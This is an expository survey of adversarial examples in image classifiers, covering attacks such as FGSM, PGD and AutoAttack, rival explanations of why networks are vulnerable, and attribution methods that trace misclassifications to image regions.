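A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A perturbation of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easy to see, but people can still read the MNIST digits because they are almost pure black and white. The CIFAR-10 pixels had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a perturbation of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

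In the best-known demonstration, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, assigned to a photograph. That ε is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The demonstration is a single example, so it doesn't give an error rate.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes work because networks behave too much like linear functions. In a single linear unit, the step raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though the largest change to any pixel stays at ε.

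A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With ε = 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the output rises by about 10.5, although no pixel has changed visibly. This effect grows more slowly with the number of inputs if networks with more inputs have smaller weights. With an average weight of 1/√n, a common scale for untrained networks, the effect is ε√n, or about 2.7 here.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that although deep networks are not linear, designers choose units such as ReLUs because they are nearly linear and therefore easy to train. They also found that as they moved a digit further along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples are not confined to tiny regions. An attacker therefore needs only a direction that roughly agrees with the gradient and a large enough step.

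This also suggests why perturbations transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they have similar gradients. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers' mistakes on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. Among examples that also fooled the second classifier, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points. The linear classifier agreed more often, as expected, but the RBF network's agreement was still well above chance. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every transferred mistake.

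The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Combining ordinary networks gave much less protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted one member.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to choose the whole perturbation, even if the gradient changes within the budget ε. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 0.05 and then lowers it at the same rate. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves past the peak and ends with a lower loss than it started with. Steps of 0.05 would reach the peak.

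Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, as the PDF attack did. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a defence. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the image.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α sign(∇J(xᵗ)).
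3. Return any pixel that has left the budget to its edge. If a pixel began at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a value of 0.54 becomes 0.53. Keep all values within the valid range for an image too.
4. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole procedure again from other random points.

Despite the word "descent", the attacker climbs the loss. The random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading.

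FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, which leaves little room to compare it with PGD. The difference is visible on networks that Mądry and colleagues made more robust by training them on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one such network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

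One-step tests can also give absurd results. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% against FGSM at ε = 0.7. At that ε, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attack ended at many perturbations that were almost at right angles to one another but had very similar losses. They inferred that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. The evidence supports this inference for the loss and networks they used. Later defences exposed weaknesses in PGD's loss and step size.

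### Standard attack suites

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness claims to these two choices. A fixed step size that works on one network may fail on another. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

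The choice of loss mattered more. With the cross-entropy loss, a very confident network has a gradient close to zero, like the PDF detector's, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant left its predictions unchanged but made PGD far more effective.

Croce and Hein designed a loss that such rescaling can't affect. If z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

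DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For scores of 10, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the new loss is −6/9, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. Across 43 defended networks, average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss. Improving the steps alone had a smaller effect, since average accuracy with cross-entropy was already down to 54.84% under the best conventional version of PGD.

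Their AutoAttack suite runs Auto-PGD with each loss and adds two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this standard.

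Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a stronger attack can always lower the measured accuracy further.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's four hand-picked attacks with a combination chosen by an algorithm.

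### Testing the linear explanation

PGD's success counts somewhat against the linear explanation. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and further steps would not improve it. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image. However, they note that the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD when the budget is small.

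Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption more directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and its slope changes at the boundaries between them. They developed an algorithm that finds every boundary crossed by the line between two images. If Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption held exactly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region.

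The line between the original and perturbed images crossed many regions. For ordinarily trained networks, it typically crossed 1.36 times as many per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, though for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more. Because different regions can have similar slopes, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

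This refutes the claim that the network is linear around an image, but not the weaker claim that the loss keeps rising along one direction. An attack needs only this rise, which can continue even if the gradient changes a great deal in the other directions.

Theory supports the weaker claim, at least for untrained networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, study fully connected networks with random weights, where the sign of the output determines the class. They prove that as the number of inputs grows, the probability that one step along the gradient flips the sign approaches 1, while the step becomes negligible compared with the length of the input. Earlier proofs limited the width of the layers and showed that the network was nearly linear in every direction around the input. Montanari and Wu need no upper limit on width,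 and show only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient.

Another family of theorems relies on high-dimensional geometry, where almost every point lies close to the boundary between two large regions. Montanari and Wu point out that these theorems explain why adversarial examples exist but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily. Their own theorem explains both, but it is stated for ℓ2 perturbations and does not address how training changes the weights.

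Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary ones. The resistant networks were therefore more linear, which is a problem for the linear account. A linear function can resist small perturbations if its slope is gentle. Near-linearity lets small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why the slope is steep in directions that mean nothing to people.

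### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason for these steep slopes. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. They define a feature as a function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

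E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For example, suppose a faint texture makes 10,000 pixels 0.01 brighter in photographs of dogs and 0.01 darker in photographs of cats, on top of random variation of 0.1 per pixel. A single pixel is almost useless for telling dogs from cats, but the sum of these differences over all the pixels is about 100 for dogs and −100 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 10, so classifying by the sum is almost never wrong. An attacker can shift a dog's sum to that of a typical cat by darkening each pixel by 0.02.

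The example works because many small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, so the two accounts are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues add that the texture helps the network classify images correctly. They use this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data will learn the same useful features.

One of their experiments tests whether perturbations contain such features. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then gave the image that label. All the new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well.

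In one version, the wrong label depended on the original class, so every cat might be labeled "dog". A network that learned to associate visible cat features with "dog" would fail on real photographs, so a network could do well on them only by learning from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that keeps only the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each image, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until that network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the original. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way showed considerable resistance to attack. This suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the architecture and the training method.

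Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the hidden features respond to small fragments of patterns that people recognise, and that these features look meaningless only in isolation.

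### Features that share directions

A different explanation starts inside the network. A layer with 500 neurons can represent more than 500 features if it assigns each one a direction and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features, and it usually stays small because few features are active at once. Suppose 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an ordinary image activates two of them at full strength, they add 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5, because small changes add up across features as they do across pixels.

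In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing.

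The evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to separate a layer's activity into features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, though FGSM raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes between results from models with known features and measurements that rely on proxies.

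Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In their artificial task, each input is evidence for one class and the class with the most evidence is correct, so they can recompute the right answer after any perturbation. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With a third as many dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

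The overlaps also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. Only 5% transferred when inputs were statistically independent, because networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

In image classifiers, the account holds best under artificial conditions. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between classes in the last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the two directly involved. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when they limited the last layer to two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large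 weights, also raised the correlation without an explicit limit on dimensions. Superposition in the last layer can therefore influence attacks, but it seems to explain little about an ordinary ten-class network. Earlier layers may matter more, but their relevant features are harder to identify.

### The region assigned to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", this region contains every possible image that the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. If the region extends in almost every direction through the space of images, then any photograph of a dog is probably close to it.

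To explore the region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured how evenly the resulting images varied in different directions, using the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix:

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of inputs if the variation is the same in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the sampled images looked like noise. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that their maxout network confidently assigned a digit to almost all images of pure noise.

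Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have regions of lower dimension, and that these regions would lie further from random images. Both predictions held across 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. Even the most robust had an effective dimension of about 250. Some samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer, but only in the most robust networks and for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

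The correlation does not establish that high dimension makes a network fragile, because fragility could instead produce the high measured dimension. Random noise varies equally in all directions. If a network is easy to fool, each noise image needs only a tiny change to reach the region, so the samples still vary in almost all directions. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, higher dimension does bring it closer to a random point, but real regions may have very different shapes.

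### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Several of these explanations could be true together, because they concern different things: the shape of the function, the patterns in the data, the arrangement of features inside the network and the size of a class's region. Some experiments also fit more than one explanation. For instance, Gorton and Lewis explain the success of training on mislabelled images by saying that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features.

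Random networks can help distinguish between the accounts. A small gradient step changes their output even though they have learned nothing from data, so predictive features can't be necessary for that kind of sensitivity. Attacks also succeed on the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, where every input is legitimate evidence, which supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows which cause dominates in a trained image classifier.

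Researchers could apply the relabelling experiment to different kinds of attack and measure how much a new network learns from each. If the new network learns to classify real images from most successful perturbations, predictive features are probably a major cause. Blind spots particular to the attacked network matter more if the new network learns nothing from most of them.

Researchers could also test the two accounts by training two networks on the same photographs, forcing them to arrange their features differently, and checking whether attacks on one work on the other. If both networks still learn the same predictive patterns, the account of Ilyas and colleagues implies that attacks should transfer, while the superposition account implies that many should fail.

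Testing the remaining accounts requires interventions other than adversarial training, because adversarial training changes linearity, superposition and effective dimension all at once. One could reduce superposition in a full-sized network while keeping its data and accuracy the same, or shrink the region it assigns to each class by training it to reject noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simple version of the second approach. They trained a maxout network until it no longer assigned digits to random noise, but one gradient step from the noise was enough to make it assign a digit again.

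## Tracing an adversarial misclassification to parts of the image

Finding which parts of an altered photograph made a classifier mislabel it is an attribution problem for which researchers can know part of the answer in advance. If an attacker changes only one petal in a photograph of a flower and the label flips, the change to that petal caused the flip. When a network recognises a flower in an unaltered photograph, nobody can say for certain which pixels ought to explain the result.

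Knowing part of the answer is valuable because the usual tests of attribution methods can be weak. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that tests based on altering the highlighted pixels are often poor at distinguishing valid methods from randomly generated maps.

### Attacks confined to one region

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, compared three attribution methods on attacks whose location they knew. They attacked the network Inception-v3 with 112 photographs they had taken themselves, so none could have been in its training data:

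1. A segmentation algorithm divides each photograph into regions of similar colour.
2. For each of the ten largest regions, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method changes only the pixels in that region, aiming for the label "wolf spider".
3. If the attack fails or stops making progress, they discard it.

This left 608 adversarial examples. Several could come from the same photograph, attacked in different places, so a method could not succeed just by highlighting the most striking object.

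They scored each map by comparing the set P of highlighted pixels with the attacked region C. The Jaccard index divides the number of pixels the two sets share by the number they cover together:

J(P, C) = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

Suppose an attacker changed 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image, and a map highlights 150 pixels, 60 of them in the attacked region. Together the two sets cover 190 pixels, so the index is 60/190, or 0.32. A map that highlighted the whole image would include every changed pixel but score only 0.10. Göpfert and colleagues also used a score based on the Hamming distance. This score is the share of all pixels on which the map and the region agree, and it is less informative when the region is small. In this example, a map that highlights nothing would score 0.90.

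Two of the methods were the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. The third, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs no gradient. It divides the image into patches called superpixels, runs the network on many altered copies, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from the patches. The weights of this model rank the patches. Göpfert and colleagues took the top 1 to 20 patches and allowed each gradient method the same number of pixels, which gave 12,160 comparisons. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 in each comparison:

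| Method | Mean rank, Jaccard | Mean rank, Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |

All three methods found the attacked region much better than a random choice of pixels. The researchers credit the success of LIME and guided backpropagation to a focus on semantics rather than just gradients. LIME's lead may have a simpler explanation. It highlights whole patches, which fit the attacked regions better than scattered dots do, even though LIME and the attacks used different segmentation algorithms.

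The Jaccard index also treats every pixel in the region as equally correct. Sign-based attacks change even pixels that hardly matter, and a gradient map scores lower for correctly ranking those pixels low. Finally, the gradient at the attacked image measures the effect of further changes, which may be largest outside the region.

All three methods also highlighted pixels that the attacker had not changed. Göpfert and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily a mistake. The network still uses the whole image, so unchanged pixels can contribute to "wolf spider" as well as to the original label. The attacked region explains why the label changed, but a correct explanation of the whole "wolf spider" score could include other pixels, which would give it less than a perfect mark.

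### Other images with a known answer

Researchers have also planted known causes in other ways to test saliency maps. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) describes attacks that add artificial reflecting points to radar images. With 10 highlighted pixels, saliency maps located 23.5% to 73.6% of these points, and with 50 pixels, 54.9% to 90.7%. Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so highlighting more pixels can never lower the score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors. The researcher stamps a trigger pattern on mislabelled training images so that the network learns to respond to the trigger, which a good saliency map should then highlight.

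*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how a supposedly known answer can mislead. The researchers studied classifiers that detect AI-generated photographs, using 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a marked region. These edits were not adversarial attacks, but the question of where the evidence lies is the same. The researchers removed the region that each explanation map highlighted and measured how far the detector's score fell.

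One detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no attribution map did better than a random map on it. Another detector responded to more of the edits. On that detector, 12 of 17 maps did better than the random map, and methods that alter the image and observe the output did best. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. An attribution method cannot trace a decision to an edit that did not influence it. The localised attacks avoid this problem because Göpfert and colleagues kept only the attempts that produced the wrong label.

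The marked regions were also unreliable. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region marked for editing. Kuturin and colleagues found much less leakage for two other tools, 1.14% and 0.19%. A localised attack has no leakage, because the algorithm cannot alter pixels outside its region.

Adversarial patches, which are small and usually visible, can be used to measure directly where in an image networks are vulnerable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) places a patch at each position of a 112-by-112 grid and records how many images the network misclassifies with the patch there but classified correctly without it. The resulting map requires no attribution method, but it shows where networks are generally vulnerable and doesn't explain an individual error.

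*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses a method based on SmoothGrad to find a patch in a single image. The image comes from a camera that a robot's control model relies on. The method computes the gradient of a score that measures how badly the image disagrees with the robot's position readings. The resulting map highlights both the patch and the robot, since both strongly affect the score, so the method has to exclude the robot's expected location.

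### Maps of attacked images

When an attack covers the whole image, researchers can still compare saliency maps made before and after it. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ImageNet photographs and the network VGG-16. With every existing method they tried, the map for the predicted class looked the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. They argue that a map that stays the same cannot explain why the decision changed, though its consistency could also count as a strength, because the map still highlights the object.

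For guided backpropagation, they traced part of the problem to the way people display the maps. In photographs of several objects, the maps for two different classes were zero at nearly the same pixels, but their average values differed by up to 80%. The usual practice is to rescale each map to the full range of colours, which hides this difference. Their enhanced version compares the two maps before displaying the result:

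1. Compute a guided backpropagation map for each of the two classes.
2. In each colour channel, divide each map by the sum of its values.
3. Subtract one map from the other and keep only the positive differences.

Suppose three pixels have the values 6, 3 and 1 in the map for "kite" and 2, 4 and 14 in the map for "vulture". Dividing each map by its sum gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "kite" and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "vulture". Subtracting the "vulture" values from the "kite" values and setting negative results to 0 gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the first pixel is the main reason for choosing "kite" over "vulture".

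In one photograph of a vulture, the enhanced map highlighted the head when an attack failed and the wings when an attack changed the label to "kite". Gu and Tresp also altered the highlighted pixels in attacked images. Altering these pixels restored more of the network's accuracy with the enhanced maps than with the other maps, but altering too many destroyed the object and lowered accuracy again. Gu and Tresp assume the attacker doesn't know about their method.

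In *SmoothLRP*, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues tried to find the pixels responsible for an adversarial misclassification using layer-wise relevance propagation. They computed each pixel's relevance in 50 noisy copies of an image and noticed that relevance varied more between copies when the image was adversarial. Because an attacker tunes a perturbation precisely, noise might disrupt it, so the pixels whose relevance varies most might be the ones the attack depends on.

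Raulf and colleagues made 253 successful adversarial examples from 300 ImageNet images. They identified 138 of these as adversarial using a threshold on the average variance, which they had set on 20 other images. For each of the 138, they turned the 1,000 most variable pixels white, about 2% of the image, and repeated this until the label changed. The correct label returned in 44 cases (32%). This is modest evidence that the variable pixels caused the misclassification, because they did not test whitening 1,000 random pixels, which might also have disrupted some of the perturbations.

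In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, Kao, Chen and colleagues compare blurring selected pixels with blurring the whole image and deleting random pixels. One of their methods adjusts a mask that blends the attacked image with a blurred copy, using integrated gradients to lower the score of the wrong class. On a 15-class subset of ImageNet attacked with projected gradient descent under an ℓ2 budget, this method restored 70.3% of the labels. Blurring the whole image restored 11.1%, and deleting random pixels restored about 26%. The choice of pixels therefore mattered, but the method chooses pixels because blurring them weakens the wrong label, so some of its success follows from how it selects them. The version based on Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, which doesn't search in this way, restored 44.4%. Compressing the attacked image as a JPEG before applying the mask raised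 the 70.3% to 96.3%, although compression alone restored 25.9%.

### Splitting a perturbation with Shapley values

None of these maps shows how the parts of a perturbation work together. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, treat the changed pixels as players in a game and use the Shapley value to share out the attack's effect. Let z(S) be the score of the target class minus that of the true class when only the changes in the set S are present. With n changed pixels, the Shapley value of pixel i is

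φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [z(S ∪ {i}) − z(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of the other pixels and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Each term is the difference that adding pixel i makes to a particular set. The values add up to the attack's total effect.

Suppose an attack changes pixels A, B and C, and z rises by 6 if at least two of the changes are present but doesn't rise with only one. The pixels play identical roles, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

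In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues asked which regions of an image let an attacker succeed with a small perturbation. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, allowed the attack to change only some of the 64 regions, and recorded how large a perturbation it needed. They estimated each region's Shapley value by repeating this with different sets of regions, which takes a lot of computation because every set requires a new attack. They also extended the image slightly at its edges so that an attack was possible even when it could not change any of the 64 regions.

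The important regions were often not the ones that changed most. In one portrait, an ℓ∞ attack spread its perturbation evenly over the image, but the important regions were mostly on the face. To compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the researchers rescaled the maps to between 0 and 1 and measured their similarity with a continuous version of the Jaccard index, which takes the smaller and larger of the two values at each position and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Across three networks and four data sets, the two attacks' attribution maps scored 0.68 to 0.76, while their maps of perturbation size scored 0.47 to 0.67.

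These numbers are less impressive than they look, because two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5, and each average comes from only ten images. Still, the attribution maps agreed more closely in every case.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues split the perturbation into components, groups of pixels that interact strongly. They define the interaction within a set S as

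I(S) = φ_S − Σ φᵢ, summed over the pixels i in S

where φ_S is the Shapley value that S receives when its pixels act as a single player. In the example, A and B together always achieve the full effect, so as a single player they receive 6. Separately they receive 2 + 2, so their interaction is 2. The algorithm builds the components from the bottom up:

1. Treat each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one unit.
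2. Estimate the interaction within groups of four neighbouring units.
3. Merge the groups whose interaction, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. In the first round the threshold admits the strongest 20% of groups, and in later rounds the strongest 50%.
4. Repeat with the merged groups until the components reach a size of 64.

Exact Shapley values would require about 2ⁿ evaluations of the network. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues divide each pixel's change into K small equal steps and estimate the effect of each step by multiplying the step by the gradient. They also sample T sets of each size instead of trying them all. This reduces the computation to the order of nKT for all the pixels together.

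They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on photographs of birds (CUB) and of everyday objects (Pascal VOC). For each component, they recorded whether it lay mainly on the object, and whether it mainly lowered the score of the true class or raised that of the target class:

| Data and network | On the object: ordinary, adversarially trained | Mainly lowers the true class: ordinary, adversarially trained |
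|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 63.8%, 80.8% | 62.8%, 77.9% |
| CUB, ResNet-34 | 69.0%, 78.6% | 44.0%, 68.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 62.6%, 84.9% | 58.2%, 82.8% |
| VOC, ResNet-18 | 55.6%, 90.4% | 34.9%, 55.3% |
| VOC, ResNet-34 | 66.2%, 85.7% | 43.8%, 63.1% |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 60.8%, 89.2% | 31.6%, 48.2% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained networks therefore acted more on the object itself and relied more on removing evidence for the correct class. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks also rely on predictive patterns people don't notice, which an attacker can add almost anywhere. The components rarely matched anything a person would name. One covered a girl's neck, some of her hair and other areas with no obvious connection.

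The components are hard to interpret because the definition of interaction can assign 0 to changes that depend on each other completely. Suppose that C has no effect and that the attack needs both A and B. A and B each have a Shapley value of 3, and as a single player they receive 6, so their interaction is 0. The algorithm can therefore miss this dependence between pixels. The comparison between networks doesn't require the components to capture every dependence of this kind, but explaining how a particular attack works does.

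### Partitioning the image by causal responsibility

A different approach divides the image instead of the perturbation. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) present ReX, a tool that finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label when everything else is masked. ReX needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients or weights. They did not build it for adversarial examples.

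ReX ranks pixels by causal responsibility, an idea from the philosophical and mathematical theory of what it means for one event to cause another. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough to keep the label. The responsibility of a pixel is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest of these minimal sets that contains it. If no minimal set contains the pixel, its responsibility is 0. Computing this exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates it by working from large rectangles down to small ones:

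1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on the 14 combinations that show some of the rectangles but not all, with the others masked.
3. Give responsibility to the rectangles in combinations that keep the label. A rectangle that is enough alone gets 1, and two that are needed together get 1/2 each.
4. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while cutting the other.
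5. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat the whole procedure from 20 random starting cuts and average the results.
7. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

ReX calls the classifier on the order of 2ˢnN times, where s is the number of pieces per cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting cuts. It took about 6 seconds per image. Gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds to produce a map, but needed additional time to extract a sufficient set from it.

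For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ReX's explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the same extraction step to other methods, the averages were 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 40.6% for integrated gradients. For a vision transformer, ReX's explanations covered 16.9% of the image and LIME's covered 22.5%. This measure favours ReX because ReX is designed to find small sufficient sets of pixels and integrated gradients is not.

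In another test, they placed black shapes over parts of photographs without changing the label, so a good explanation should avoid the shapes. For ResNet-50, 97.4% of the explanation from ReX lay outside them, compared with 89.2% for LIME and 85.1% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, reached 91.9% with explanations that covered two thirds of the image.

ReX would search an adversarial example for a small part of the image that still produces the wrong label. This should work well for a patch, which is compact and effective by itself, but a faint perturbation spread across the whole image is harder to trace. The search relies on the most responsible pixels being in the most responsible rectangles, and Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail for adversarial images in particular. If the attack works only when thousands of small changes act together, masking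 most of the image in the first step could remove the wrong label, leaving the search with no region to refine.

Later work has extended the tool and used it for attacks. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adds necessary sets to the sufficient ones. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) suggests that the size of a model's sufficient sets indicates how well it performs on unusual images, at least the masked ones that ReX produces. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) uses the sufficient sets to plan attacks on object detectors, much as Papernot and colleagues used saliency maps.

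### Perturbations that act through interactions

All of these methods return a list of pixels or regions, but the error might depend on how the changes combine, which a list doesn't show. In the three-pixel example, z rises by 6 if at least two of the changes A, B and C are present. Suppose that in a second attack, z rises by 6 only if all three are present. Each pixel has a Shapley value of 2 in both attacks, but undoing any one change stops the second attack completely and has no effect on the first.

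*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves a related result for any game with at least three players. Two such games can have the same Shapley values but different best orders for adding the players, as judged by something like an insertion test.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, measure the cooperation between pixels directly. Let v(S) be the log-probability of a class when only the pixels in S are visible. The interaction between pixels i and j, given S, is

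Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

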